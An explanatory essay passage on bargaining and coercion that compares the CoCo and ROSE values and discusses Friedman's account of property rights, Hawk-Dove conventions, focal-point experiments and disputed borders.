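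Diffractor's first alternative was to let the fallback be something each side would do in its own interest if talks failed, and then to split the gains equally. This works well in the trumpet example. The racketeer gets nothing because he would stay in bed, and the hobbyist gets $70 because he would play. But more complicated games may have many such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose between them.

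The price can also jump from nothing to about $50, depending on whether a neighbour dislikes playing by one cent or enjoys it by one cent. The racketeer therefore has a strong incentive to fake a very slight enjoyment of the trumpet.

### The ROSE value

Later in 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It averages the results of two hypothetical versions of the game, each giving one player the initiative.

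The player with the initiative commits himself to a move, expecting the other to reply selfishly. If a different reply would give the two of them a larger total payoff, he can pay the other player to choose it, but he only has to match what the other would have got from the selfish reply. The most he can extract with a given move is therefore the largest total payoff still available after it, minus the other player's payoff from the selfish reply. He picks the move that makes this amount largest, and the other player gets the best total payoff in the whole game minus that amount.

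If we call these largest extractable amounts E₁ and E₂, player 1's ROSE value is M/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2 and player 2's is M/2 + (E₂ − E₁)/2. The formula has the same form as the CoCo value, but it compares how much the players can extract rather than how far ahead they can finish.

In the strike example, suppose player 1 has the initiative. If he does nothing, the total is 0 and player 2 gets 0, so player 1 extracts 0. If he strikes, the total falls to −5 and player 2's payoff falls to −4, so player 1 extracts −1 and does better by doing nothing. When player 2 has the initiative, he expects player 1 to do nothing anyway and owes him nothing for it. Both ROSE values and the tribute are 0.

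The strike brings no gain because player 2's loss of 4 lowers both the total and the amount subtracted from it. This also explains Diffractor's theorem about destructive options. Suppose every player has buttons that destroy other players' payoffs without reducing his own, and he can press them alongside any ordinary move. The buttons can be as powerful as we like, and one player's can be far stronger than another's. The theorem shows that everyone's ROSE value stays the same, so nobody gains a bargaining advantage from having the buttons.

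When only one player has any moves, as in the strike example, Diffractor also proves that no other division meets five conditions, one of which is that destructive buttons should make no difference. The proof therefore assumes that such weapons should not be rewarded, and it would not persuade someone who thought they should be. When both players have moves, Diffractor has no uniqueness proof that he finds fully satisfying.

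The table shows how far apart the formulas are. It gives the monthly price each one sets for a trumpet-playing neighbour's silence, depending on how much the neighbour likes playing, and assumes that quiet is still worth $100 to the sleeper.

| What playing is worth to the neighbour | CoCo value | Own-interest fallback, equal split | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$10 (the racketeer) | $45 | $0 | $0 |
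| −1 cent | about $50 | $0 | $0 |
| +1 cent | about $50 | about $50 | 1 cent |
| $40 (the hobbyist) | $70 | $70 | $40 |

Under the ROSE value, the sleeper pays the hobbyist but not the racketeer, with no sudden jump in payment between the two cases. The formula in effect applies Schelling's distinction, since a neighbour is paid only for giving up what he would have done anyway. But the hobbyist receives only what playing was worth to him, plus perhaps a cent to make him prefer the deal, and the sleeper keeps the remaining $60 of the gain.

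### The baker's loaf

One reader of Diffractor's proposal objected that it would ruin an honest baker. The baker has already made a loaf, which he can give to a customer or throw in the bin. He has no use for it, so his ROSE value is zero, and under the proposal the customer should pay him a cent.

The baker could telephone the customer before he starts. If the ingredients cost $1 and she is sure to want the loaf, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 on the days she does. This keeps him in business, much as a salvage price that covers the cost of the search keeps whalers looking for wrecks. But he still makes only a cent over his costs on average, and the arrangement gets complicated if the customer wants bread badly on some days and only slightly on others.

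The baker does better under the CoCo value. If the loaf is worth $4 to the customer, she pays him $2. But he gets this money for the same reason that the man who strikes gets his. Suppose we set the customer's payoff at 0 when she gets the loaf for free. Her payoff is then −4 if the baker bins it, and his is 0 either way. The payoffs are the same when a man can strike her, lowering her payoff by 4 without changing his own.

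Both formulas assume that adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs raises that player's result by the same constant and changes nothing else. A customer with an extra $100 in a drawer at home shouldn't have to pay more for bread, so the assumption seems reasonable, but any formula that makes it must treat a baker who withholds a loaf the same as a man who inflicts an equal harm. The CoCo value rewards both, while the ROSE value rewards neither. Nash's 1950 rule can treat them differently, but only because someone specifies the disagreement point.

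### Threats with conditions

The theorem about destructive buttons covers harm that occurs whatever the victim does. Diffractor acknowledges that harm that depends on the victim's choice can still benefit whoever threatens it.

Suppose player 2 has $10, which he can keep or hand over, and player 1 can set up a strike that happens only if player 2 keeps it. The strike would cost player 1 $1 and player 2 $12. Without the strike option, player 1's ROSE value is zero. With it, he takes the whole $10 when he has the initiative, because a player 2 who cares only about his own payoff would rather lose $10 than $12. When player 2 has the initiative, he keeps his money, so the average tribute is $5.

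Under the ROSE value, a more violent strike at least wouldn't raise the tribute, because the tribute depends on how much player 1 can get by threatening. If the strike cost player 2 $1,000 instead of $12, player 1's ROSE value would still be $5, while his CoCo value would rise from $5.50 to the full $10.

Another reader asked whether a formula should resist all such threats. A householder who will fight anyone who tries to steal his gold is also making harm conditional on someone else's choice. A formula that ignored his willingness to fight would treat his gold as undefended. The same difficulty arises with the woman who kicks when a thief grabs her purse. Conditional harms can also be hard to tell apart from conditional rewards, because "I'll pay you if you do this" and "I'll withhold your pay if you don't" may describe the same arrangement.

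### More than one answer

The ROSE value gives a single answer when the players can pay each other in money. When they can't, and must agree on an outcome or both take the disagreement payoffs, there may be several ROSE solutions. Diffractor draws an example with three. All of them are better for both players than tossing a coin and letting the winner choose his favourite among the deals the loser would rather accept than walk away from. But the players may prefer different solutions, so they still have something to bargain over. Nash's product rule always picks one outcome in problems of this kind.

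Diffractor suggests that the players could apply the formula again to choose among its own solutions. If that round also left several, they could agree that nobody should end up worse off than under the worst of them, and start another round from there. He expects the disagreement to shrink quickly but hasn't proved that it does. A reader objected that one obstinate player could still threaten to wreck everything over the last small disagreement.

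Even with money, the answer depends on which moves are counted. If the hobbyist can only play or not play, his ROSE value is $40. If both neighbours can also commit to a price, and there is silence only when their prices match, it rises to $70. The sleeper could sincerely describe the game the first way and the hobbyist the second.

### Both sides have to use it

When players can sign contracts and make commitments, game theory usually allows very many stable outcomes. Kalai and Kalai offer the CoCo value as a focal point for choosing among them, but they don't claim that people actually bargain by this formula. They intend it mainly for an arbitrator whom both parties choose to use, although the parties could also calculate it themselves.

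A focal point is of little use when the two sides choose different ones. Suppose the sleeper uses the ROSE value and the racketeer uses the CoCo value. The racketeer believes he is entitled to $45 and can cite a theorem with six reasonable conditions in support. The sleeper, working from the same payoffs, concludes that any payment would be tribute. With the hobbyist, the two formulas give $40 and $70, and each man has an obvious reason to prefer the one that favours him.

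They would also need to agree on the payoffs. Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's tastes. Kalai and Kalai extend their theory to private information, but only about things that both parties can check afterwards, such as whether it was sunny at the beach. Their extension doesn't cover how much someone enjoys owning a work of art or playing the trumpet. Under the ROSE value, a racketeer who successfully poses as the hobbyist collects $40.

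Treutlein suggests that people who cannot talk might still arrive at the same formula, because they are more likely to find a rule that follows from a few plausible assumptions and that economists have already discovered. He describes this as a judgement of psychological plausibility, without a formal model. By that standard, the sleeper might do best to use Nash's rule simply because it is famous, and hope that his neighbour has the same disagreement point in mind.

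## How does one line come to be shared?

Two neighbours can follow Nash's rule only if both know it, but anyone can see a stream and treat it as a boundary. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, Friedman tries to explain how two people could come to respect a boundary without a court to enforce it, a formula to calculate it or any agreement about what is fair. He calls the account positive because it describes what people do rather than what they ought to do or what the law requires.

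Friedman argues that neither morality nor law fully explains why people respect property claims. Almost any piece of land has probably been unjustly seized at some point, yet neighbours respect the current holder's claim. Law depends on the very behaviour it is supposed to explain. The police will arrest a man who steals a farmer's sheep, but they come to work because the state can collect taxes and they can keep their wages, and other people have to respect those rights too. Friedman also cites Hong Kong, which Communist China left in British hands for decades, even though it had no moral regard for Britain's claim and international law was weak.

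### The stream, the tribute and the contract

Friedman starts with two people, say farmers, who have no government. Each can rob or injure the other at some loss to himself, and each can spend resources on guarding his own farm. Raiding and guarding are both wasteful, so the farmers would gain by agreeing on who owns what and leaving each other alone. But they could agree on many different terms, including some that give one farmer a right to tribute from the other, so they have the same bargaining problem as the sleeper and the hobbyist.

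If two neighboring farmers are about equally strong and a stream runs between their farms, Friedman expects them to agree that each owns the land on his own side and that neither pays the other.

Suppose that one of them is slightly stronger and asks for a sheep a year as well. He can correctly point out that losing a sheep is less harmful than fighting. The other farmer can still believably refuse, because giving nothing is an obvious place to stop, and once he has given one sheep he has no obvious reason to refuse two. If he gives in, he loses the only stopping place they had as well as the sheep, so he has to expect larger demands later and a fight whenever he rejects one. He may reasonably prefer to fight now, and the stronger farmer can work this out.

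Friedman later applied the argument to a suburban example. A man tells his neighbour that driving to the dump is a nuisance, so from now on he will tip his rubbish over the fence. Clearing it up would take the neighbour $10 or $20 worth of effort a week, and getting the authorities to act would cost more. The man offers to keep using the dump if the neighbour pays him $5 a week. Friedman predicts that the neighbour will tell him to go to hell and then, if the rubbish arrives, spend much more than $5 a week pestering the authorities.

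Friedman also has to explain why an agreement that nobody can enforce should change anything. The day after the farmers agree on the stream, they have the same weapons and want the same land as before. His answer is that the agreement itself becomes a focal point. Both farmers know what they agreed, and no other arrangement now stands out in the same way, even if they reached this one by luck. Either farmer can threaten to go back to fighting if the other breaks the agreement, even in a small way. The other has reason to believe him, just as he had reason to believe the farmer who would not part with one sheep.

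Later contracts work in the same way. Suppose one farmer promises the other a bushel of apples for cutting down a tree that shades his orchard. The neighbour cuts down the tree, but the owner refuses to pay, so the neighbour threatens to chop down the whole orchard unless he gets his apples. He is no stronger than he was before the deal, and he could have made the same threat then. But then he would have been trying to change the terms on which they were living in peace, whereas now he is trying to restore the terms they agreed. Friedman concludes that the neighbour now has more reason to carry out the threat and the owner has less reason to resist it. This is plausible, since the owner can pay what he owes without suggesting that he would give in to demands for apples he doesn't owe.

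Most tests for telling threats from offers would miss this difference. The mutual-harm test classifies both demands as threats, because chopping down the orchard would hurt both men whether or not there had been a deal. The two demands also involve the same harm and the same bushel of apples. Wertheimer could distinguish them by saying that the neighbour now has a right to the apples, but Friedman is trying to explain where such rights come from.

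### A reputation for extortion

Economists would normally explain the orchard case by reputation. The owner pays because he wants to be known for keeping his promises. If he doesn't pay, the neighbour punishes him because he wants to be known for enforcing his contracts. Friedman thinks this explanation is partly right but has two gaps.

A reputation requires other people to recognise a pattern. A man could follow the rule "always enforce", or the rule "back down on the first, third and fifth occasions and fight on the second and fourth". Logically, each is a single strategy that he could follow without exception, but only "always enforce" strikes us as consistent. Friedman attributes this to the way we classify behaviour.

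The other gap is more serious, because an extortionist could use a reputation too. If it is worth fighting over a bushel of apples to gain a reputation for collecting debts, it might be equally worth fighting to gain one for collecting whatever one demands. The neighbour with the axe could then have demanded the apples without cutting down the tree.

Friedman replies that a contract, unlike a bare demand, creates a conspicuous point at which to fight. He explains this more fully in the rubbish story, where the man next door might try to copy the householder's stubbornness by swearing to go on dumping whatever the consequences. Friedman says the householder won't believe him. Both can see that paying nothing is different in kind from paying something, so a householder who insists on paying nothing has a clear position to defend. A man who demands $5 could just as well have asked for $4 or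 $6, so he has no special reason to stand firm. By the same argument, the householder could not convincingly claim a right to a small weekly payment as well as to no rubbish.

The reply works as long as paying nothing is the only outcome that stands out. Friedman's own theory gives some reason to doubt that it always will be. He says that any agreement becomes a focal point once people have made it, however they came to make it, which must include an agreement to pay tribute. If a village near the Scottish border had handed over the same number of cattle every spring for thirty years, everyone would have known the number, and a village that stopped would have seemed to be breaking the peace. An extortionist would then mainly need to get through the first few years. Protection rackets do exist, and the one in Armstrong's example, with twenty shops on its list, profits from the kind of reputation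 that Friedman thinks is hard to acquire.

Friedman more or less accepts this for governments. He regards the tax collector as morally equivalent to a thief, but he pays the tax collector and would fight the thief, because he knows that other people will resist only the thief. His later account defines a government as an institution against which people have dropped the commitments they would use to defend their rights against anybody else. He credits the economist Earl Thompson with a simple model of how a ruler could achieve this. The ruler commits himself to killing any of three subordinates who disobey him, whatever the consequences for himself. He orders each of them to make the same commitment towards three more people, and so on down, until the chain contains enough people to frighten everybody outside it. Everyone then obeys out of self-interest, and nobody has to think the ruler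 legitimate. A line that includes tribute can therefore be as stable as one that excludes it.

### Staying firm

Even when paying nothing stands out, a victim has to resist the temptation to pay. The familiar reason for resisting is that an aggressor who is paid will come back for more, as the Vikings do in Kipling's poem about the Danegeld, the money that English kings paid them. Friedman doesn't think this reason is enough, because the aggressor may be able to keep the payment secret and bind himself to ask for nothing else, and sometimes a fight today would cost more than all the later payments.

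He fills the gap with an argument he credits to Robert Frank and others. It would be best to look as if one would never give in, but be ready to do so if the bluff failed. But people are not very good at lying about their own character. The next best thing may be to be truly stubborn, which deters most demands, and to accept occasionally having to fight when giving in would have been better.

Some animals do this without law or moral philosophy. In Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights*, Friedman describes birds and fish that mark out a territory and attack an intruder of their own species more fiercely the farther in it comes. Unless one animal is much stronger, a fight to the death is bad even for the winner, so the intruder usually turns back. He believes human rights rest on similar commitments. Each person has a view of what he is entitled to and will accept unreasonably large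 losses to defend it, and life is peaceful as long as people's claims rarely conflict.

Friedman adds that some kinds of claim overlap less than others. Everybody can insist on being left alone without getting in anyone else's way, but if people insisted equally hard that others provide them with some outcome, their claims would almost inevitably conflict. This conclusion suits Friedman's libertarian politics but doesn't depend on them. The sleeper and the hobbyist conflict because each wants to decide what happens to the same air at 3 a.m.

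Friedman's favourite example from politics is the Falklands War. In 1982 Argentina seized a group of sparsely inhabited islands in the South Atlantic, and Britain sent a fleet to take them back. According to Friedman, it would have been much cheaper to bring all the islanders to England and support them for the rest of their lives. But other countries could recognise a policy of defending every British boundary, whereas a policy of defending every boundary except that one would have made them question whether Britain would defend the next. This may well explain why Britain fought, but it explains less well why Argentina invaded, since a commitment that everyone recognises should have deterred the invasion. Either the Argentines didn't believe Britain was committed or they had a different boundary in mind.

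### Law and custom

Laws can move a focal point by changing the categories that people use. Friedman says his willingness to bargain with the owner of the soap factory depends on what courts have recognised as property. If they have recognised property in water but not in air, a man whose stretch of river is polluted will see it as aggression and fight back, perhaps even illegally, while a man whose air is polluted will see it as an inconvenience and negotiate, even though the harm might be the same. Friedman thinks such a law partly enforces itself because it changes what people are willing to fight over, and that the pattern of rights might survive even if the state lost the power to punish anyone.

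Law has a more modest role here than it usually has in discussions of coercion. A court that declares neighbours entitled to silence after midnight might never hear a case about trumpets, but it would still have told both the trumpet player and the neighbour trying to sleep that the player is the one asking for a favour.

But legislation does not explain everything. Some rights that people respect have no legal rule behind them, and most drivers ignore speed limits they disagree with. Sometimes people even follow a rule that contradicts the law. Friedman cites the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of rural Shasta County, California, where neighbours settled disputes about straying cattle and the cost of fences by local custom, regardless of the law.

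Friedman conjectures that such customs start small. Two neighbours who agree on a sensible rule do better than two who quarrel, so others copy them, and groups with similar rules merge. He supports this with one of Ellickson's cases, nineteenth-century whaling. Crews often disputed a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had brought in. Any two captains could benefit by agreeing on a rule for such whales, even if no other captain followed it. Whalers did develop such rules, and changed them quickly when they began hunting a different species. A limit on the total catch would have been more valuable in the long run, but it would have helped only if nearly everyone obeyed it. The whalers never developed one, and hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

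Friedman only sketches this conjecture, but it implies that some lines between bargaining and coercion are easier to establish than others. The sleeper and one neighbour can benefit from a shared rule about payments for silence even if the rest of the street has never heard of it. A rule that protects people only when every possible victim refuses to pay would be much harder to build up this way.

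### What a shared line is worth

The Hawk-Dove game shows roughly how much loss a convention about ownership can prevent. Two people want something worth 4 to each. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, they share it and get 2 each. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 or of losing and suffering an injury worth −10, so each gets −3 on average.

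| | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −3 | 4 |
| **Yield** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose nothing distinguishes the two people. Each would do better to fight someone who always yields and to yield to someone who always fights. In equilibrium, each person fights 40 per cent of the time. Fighting then brings an average of 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 per meeting, and yielding brings 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Both people fight in 16 per cent of meetings.

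Now suppose that one of them was there first, both know it, and both follow the rule "owner fights, intruder yields". They never fight. If each person is the owner half the time, he gets 4 in half of his meetings and nothing in the rest, an average of 2. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because an intruder who attacked an owner would get −3 instead of 0, and an owner who gave way to a yielding intruder would get 2 instead of 4.

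The payoffs do not explain why the owner is the one who fights. The opposite rule, "intruder fights, owner yields", also prevents all fighting and gives each person 2, and so does "the taller one fights". But two people following different rules could both end up fighting, however sensible each rule was. They need a mark that both can observe and interpret in the same way, such as the stream for Friedman's farmers.

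A simple extension illustrates how much disagreement such a rule can survive. The figures are invented for the purpose and don't come from any experiment. Suppose that both people follow "owner fights, intruder yields", but that with probability *e* they disagree about who owns the thing. In half of these cases each thinks he is the owner, so they fight and get −3 each. In the other half each thinks the other is the owner, so both hold back and get 2 each. A disagreement therefore gives each person −0.5 on average, and the overall payoff is

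(1 − *e*) × 2 + *e* × (−0.5) = 2 − 2.5*e*

When *e* is 0.32, this comes to 1.2, the same as having no convention. The rule helps if people disagree about ownership in one meeting out of ten, but does harm if they disagree in four out of ten. People are probably more likely to claim too much than too little. If both people claimed ownership in every disagreement, the payoff would be 2 − 5*e*, and the benefit would disappear when *e* reached 0.16.

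In the original version, people can also get stuck with a rule that no longer helps them. At *e* = 0.35 each person gets about 1.13 per meeting, less than if the rule had never existed. But someone who thinks he is the owner still expects the other to yield 65 per cent of the time, so fighting brings him 1.55 and yielding only 1.30. Until *e* reaches 0.4, neither person can gain by dropping the rule on his own.

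### Who fights for what in the laboratory

People seem to pick up the rule that favours owners quite readily. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had participants control characters in a virtual world who could forage for food and fight over it, and participants could convert the food into cash. The environment had ten participants, according to an earlier abstract of the study, *Mine and Thine*. The experimenters varied only how the food was laid out. When it grew in clusters, the first character to reach a patch was more likely to win it. When it was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and arriving first gave no such advantage.

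This is roughly what we would expect from the Hawk-Dove game, since a rule for avoiding fights is worth little where fights are rare. It also fits Friedman's idea that people can develop property without a government. But "more likely to win" is a much weaker result than an intruder who always yields. Clusters of food may also help a convention because, unlike an evenly covered field, they give people something worth fighting over and have visible edges.

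Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti tested the Hawk-Dove game in a laboratory and varied how people came to possess the thing at stake. They report in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) that possession led people to coordinate only on the rule that the possessor fights and the intruder yields, although the reverse rule would have saved them just as much. They coordinated best when the possessor had earned the thing. Friedman's theory leaves out merit, since he wants it to work among people with no moral beliefs. The result suggests that a line is easier to share when people also think it is deserved, but it doesn't refute him, because earning something may simply make possession more conspicuous.

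Some scholars doubt that property actually began this way. *From Masters of Slaves to Lords of Lands* (2025) distinguishes territorial behaviour from social dominance and argues that dominance largely governed early human property. People in those societies had rights to use land according to their rank, rather than their own plots with borders they defended against everyone else. Animals killed in the hunt were an important form of property. If this is correct, two equals meeting at a stream are a poor picture of the origin of property, and Thompson's ruler with his chain of frightened subordinates may be a better one. Friedman could still be right about how a line holds once people share it, but he would lose part of his explanation for why the first lines ran where they did.

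### Focal points when interests conflict

Friedman's farmers want different things, so his theory depends on focal points working even when each side would prefer another outcome. Experiments on whether they do have had mixed results.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, had pairs of people bargain over valuable objects without communicating. Each player proposed which objects she would take. The experimenters also added cues to the layout that linked particular objects to particular players but did not affect the objects' value. Players wasted less of the available money when the cues were present, even in games where no efficient division was equal, as when two people have to share three identical coins. The cues also produced systematically unequal results, so some players must have let the others have more because of the layout alone.

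That supports Friedman, but *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found a much more fragile effect. Participants chose between the famous Sears Tower and another Chicago skyscraper, and would win money only if their partner chose the same building. When a match on either building would give both players $100, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. When a match would give one player $101 and the other $100, with a different player getting the extra dollar at each building, only 60 per cent of 99 people chose it.

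Two people picked at random from the group with equal prizes would have matched about 82 per cent of the time. With an extra dollar at stake, the figure is about 52 per cent, hardly better than chance. In these hypothetical games, Crawford and colleagues told participants to suppose they had been matched with a University of Chicago student. People might try harder to coordinate if they could really lose $100 by failing.

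The game also makes Schelling's heads-or-tails experiment look less impressive. Most of the players who would have preferred tails chose heads, but if we paired all his players at random, only 58 per cent of the pairs would match, and the rest would get nothing.

A single extra dollar could stop players from coordinating. A player who expects his partner to go for the extra dollar should choose the building his partner prefers. If the partner reasons the same way, they end up choosing different buildings. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* suggests two ideas that might explain the detailed pattern of failures. In "level-k" thinking, each player assumes that the other reasons one step less deeply and responds to what he expects the other to do. In "team reasoning", players ask what would be best for the pair and then do their part. People who reason as a team easily coordinate on the Sears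 Tower, but the extra dollar may lead them to think as individuals.

Raising the stakes does not seem to help players coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the prizes and found that larger ones made players more likely to choose the conspicuous option when their interests were the same, but made no difference to how often they coordinated when their interests differed.

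The cues may have worked so much better for Isoni and colleagues because the task was different. Choosing between two buildings with different prizes draws attention to who gets more. Claiming objects is closer to everyday ownership, and most people are used to leaving alone things that are next to somebody else. If this is right, people will share a line more easily when they see it as settling which things are theirs than when they see it as settling who gets the better deal. The racketeer's demand can be described either way, since the sleeper will say that his quiet nights belong to him and the racketeer will say that $50 is a reasonable price.

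Friedman's farmers can also talk. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, let players negotiate over valuable objects up to a deadline, and placed the objects in positions unrelated to their value. In some games the positions suggested a division that was unequal or wasteful. The players strongly tended to agree on efficient divisions that minimized inequality. This is better evidence than Schelling had about what happens when people can communicate, but it supports him only in part, because equal shares are conspicuous too and seem able to outweigh a division suggested only by layout. The farmers might therefore keep arguing if using a stream as the boundary left one of them with four-fifths of the good land.

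### Borders between states

Governments, which have far more at stake than students in an experiment, also seem to look for lines that already exist. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) collected data on the international borders created by secession, partition and the use of force in the twentieth century. They argue that states tended to adopt earlier administrative frontiers, such as those between provinces, and did not generally draw borders to fit nationalist principles.

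Carter and Goemans argue that an old frontier solves two problems. In the short run, governments that each want more land have to settle on a line. Afterwards, people on both sides have to coordinate on where one jurisdiction ends and the other begins. The old line is already on the maps, and a government that proposes moving it a little in its own favour will have trouble explaining why it should move no further. New borders that follow administrative frontiers also become stable much faster than other new borders.

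Friedman would predict this pattern, but it has other possible explanations. An old provincial boundary comes with roads, land records and local officials on each side, which make it easier to keep whether or not anyone finds it conspicuous. Governments may also be more willing to keep the old line where they had little to quarrel about, in which case some of those borders would have been peaceful anyway. The practice is also not universal. After the First World War, military, economic and ethnic considerations influenced the new boundaries in Europe and the Near East.

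An old line can also be clear and still fail to prevent a war. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the boundaries between its republics became international borders. Everyone knew that the old boundary put Nagorno-Karabakh, where most people were Armenian, inside Azerbaijan, but Armenians and Azerbaijanis went to war over the region anyway.

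## Why do two parties put the line in different places?

In Nagorno-Karabakh, the two sides agreed about where the old boundary ran but not about whether it should matter more than who lived there. Two parties can disagree about a line without either lying. They may use different categories, so that what stands out to one means nothing to the other. They may both see several conspicuous lines but prefer different ones. Or each may sincerely judge that fairness favours its own side. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies, and more information can make the disagreement worse.

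### Different categories

In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, Friedman imagines showing two people the numbers 2, 5, 9, 25, 69, 73, 82, 96, 100, 126 and 150, and rewarding them if they independently choose the same one. Two mathematicians would probably both choose 2, the only even prime. Most other people would choose 100, which to a mathematician is only one of three perfect squares on the list. People who can't read might settle on 69 because of its symmetrical shape.

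Each pair of players is looking for a way of sorting the numbers that leaves one number on its own. Looking for a prime isn't enough, because the list contains three, and two players who each picked a prime at random would match only a third of the time. Friedman points out that the players can succeed only because their minds are limited. Someone who could think of every property of every number would find something unique about each of the eleven, so none would stand out.

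If we pair a mathematician with a shopkeeper, the mathematician may well choose 2 and the shopkeeper 100, and they win nothing, although neither has made a mistake. Telling them more about the numbers wouldn't help, but they might do better if they knew about each other. Even then, if both switch, their numbers still won't match. One has to switch while the other doesn't, and both have to know which one will switch.

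Friedman infers that violence is especially likely where cultures meet, because a focal point can settle a conflict peacefully only if both sides agree about which outcomes are unique. He gives no data for this, but an example in Schlicht (1995), *Hume's Counterpoint*, suggests how it might happen. Among the Zuni of New Mexico, according to an anthropologist, a man who had let his field go out of cultivation could not refuse a neighbour who wanted to plant it. The field was still his, but it would have been "mean" to demand it back while the neighbour was using it. If an outsider bought such a field, left it idle and then threatened a neighbour who planted it, the outsider would think he was responding to a trespass, while the neighbour would think he had done something ordinary and that the threats were unprovoked.

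Still, peoples who meet at a frontier often want the same land and share no court, so they might fight even if they classified everything the same way. Cultural differences also don't always prevent a bargain. Schlicht mentions "silent trade", in which tribes with no common language exchange goods through take-it-or-leave-it offers. This may work because both sides can easily recognise a refusal.

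Talk should help more here than with the other causes, since people can teach each other their categories. Friedman thinks a conversation about prime numbers before the players saw the list might change what they chose. But when their interests differ, he expects each side to try to make the other see the situation in the way that suits its own interests. A third party could solve the number game by calling out any number, because the players don't care which one they choose. In a dispute over an idle field, the owner cares about the outcome, and a Zuni elder and an outside judge might well give the field to different people. Friedman's argument rests on a thought experiment, so it is hard to say how much real violence it explains.

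### More than one conspicuous line

People who share all their categories can still put the line in different places. In another of Friedman's examples, two people are dividing a dollar. Both believe that they should consider utility, roughly the good that money does someone, and that an extra dollar does a third as much good for a person with three times the income. If one earns $30,000 and the other $90,000, an equal division of utility gives the poorer one 25 cents and the richer one 75, while an equal division of money gives them 50 cents each. Friedman expects the richer one to remind the other of their shared belief in utility. If they were splitting a restaurant bill, the same belief would require the richer one to pay three-quarters of it, and he would probably prefer to talk about equal shares of money.

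The lines people can see depend on what they know. Suppose two players divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize. The first player's prize is $20 and the second's is $5. An even split gives them equal chances of winning, while 20 tickets for the first player and 80 for the second gives them equal expected winnings of $4. When each player knows only his own prize, only the even split stands out. If the second player learns that the first player's prize is $20, he has a respectable reason to ask for 80 tickets. But if the first player doesn't know that the prizes differ, the demand will look like greed to him.

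Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, studied bargains of this kind by varying which facts each bargainer knew. The results depended on who knew what, and some of the effects depended on whether a fact was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew it, both knew that the other knew it, and so on. More information doesn't always bring people closer together, because it can reveal a second defensible division where they had seen only one.

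Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, studied bargaining with two conspicuous divisions in which one side can also commit itself. They told each of 172 participants that they were one of two department heads in a company. In the past, the better performer had received 75 per cent of the salary budget and the other 25 per cent. The budget had since shrunk, so the company could no longer afford the old salaries, and the two had to divide what was left. A general-knowledge quiz determined who was the high performer. The low performer could appeal to equality, and the high performer could appeal to the precedent. Gächter and Riedl, whose earlier design they followed, describe such an entitlement as a "moral property right" that influences negotiators regardless of their legal rights.

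In one version of the experiment, each pair exchanged offers and messages for up to ten minutes. In another, the high performer could end the talks at any time with a final offer that the low performer had to accept or reject. In the last version, the high performer made a final offer and nobody could talk. Both players got nothing if they failed to agree.

| | Talk only | Talk with an optional final offer | Final offer only |
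|---|---|---|---|
| High performer's average share when they agreed | 55% | 60% | 64% |
| His fair share, according to high performers | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| His fair share, according to low performers | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 28 |

The power to make a final offer got the high performers more money but hardly changed what anyone thought was fair. It didn't change the opening offers either. In both versions with talk, high performers who opened the bargaining asked for a little over 70 per cent on average, and low performers who opened offered them 46 per cent. But when the high performer opened, the low performer's first counter-offer gave him 45 per cent on average if he had no final offer to make, and 54 per cent if he did. Only three of the 29 high performers who could make a final offer did so. Low performers seem to have given way to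 the high performers' power without coming to think that they deserved more.

Nearly all the settlements fell between the two conspicuous divisions, and only three of the 86 pairs failed to agree, so competing lines need not prevent agreement. Talk doesn't seem to explain this, since pairs who couldn't talk also nearly always agreed. Bolton and Karagözoğlu suggest that most people will accept anything between the two lines, but a few would rather get nothing than accept less than their own line gives them, so two such people could never agree.

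Everyone in this experiment accepted that the budget was to be shared. People often find it harder to compromise on the line between bargaining and coercion. The householder in Friedman's rubbish story, who insists on paying nothing, won't see $2.50 a week as halfway between two reasonable positions.

Territory can be hard to split for the same reason. Scott Abramson and David Carter argue in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (2016) that rival historical borders lead to territorial claims. A government that dislikes the present border can point to an older one. This complicates the earlier finding that new borders tend to follow old administrative lines, because a region that has changed hands several times has several old lines that a new border could follow.

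The two sides can also appeal to different principles, as Schlicht shows with the Falklands. He draws on the philosopher David Hume, who suspected that the rules of property come mainly from the imagination, which tends to join a person to a thing that already seems connected with him. Possessing something first, or for a long time, creates such a connection. Hume also thought that a small thing tends to go with a larger one it is attached to, a rule he called accession. By this rule, the fruit in a man's garden belongs to him even before he picks it, and the Orkneys seem to go with Great Britain. Britain could claim the Falklands because it had occupied them, while Argentina could claim them by accession, because they are small and closer to Argentina than to any other country.

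One of Hume's own cases is even harder to settle. Two groups of Greek colonists heard that a nearby city was deserted, and each sent a messenger to claim it. The messengers raced, and when the slower one saw he would lose, he threw his spear into the city gate before his rival reached it. Hume thought nobody could decide who owned the city, because the imagination has no exact standard for comparing the two claims. More information would not have helped, since everybody knew what had happened.

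Schlicht argues that the tendencies that create property inevitably create conflicting convictions about it too. His example is rented housing in Germany. Under the contract, the flat belongs to the landlord, but long possession makes it seem to belong to the tenant as well. The law came to protect tenants against eviction and rent increases, and the German supreme court ruled that the constitution's protection of property covered these rights too. When the landlord asks for a higher rent or wants the flat back, he may think he is bargaining over something he owns, while the tenant thinks he is being threatened with the loss of his home.

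This explanation is persuasive, but finding two of Hume's rules behind a past dispute is easier than predicting which disputes will occur. For example, the Channel Islands are small and much closer to France than to England, yet France doesn't claim them.

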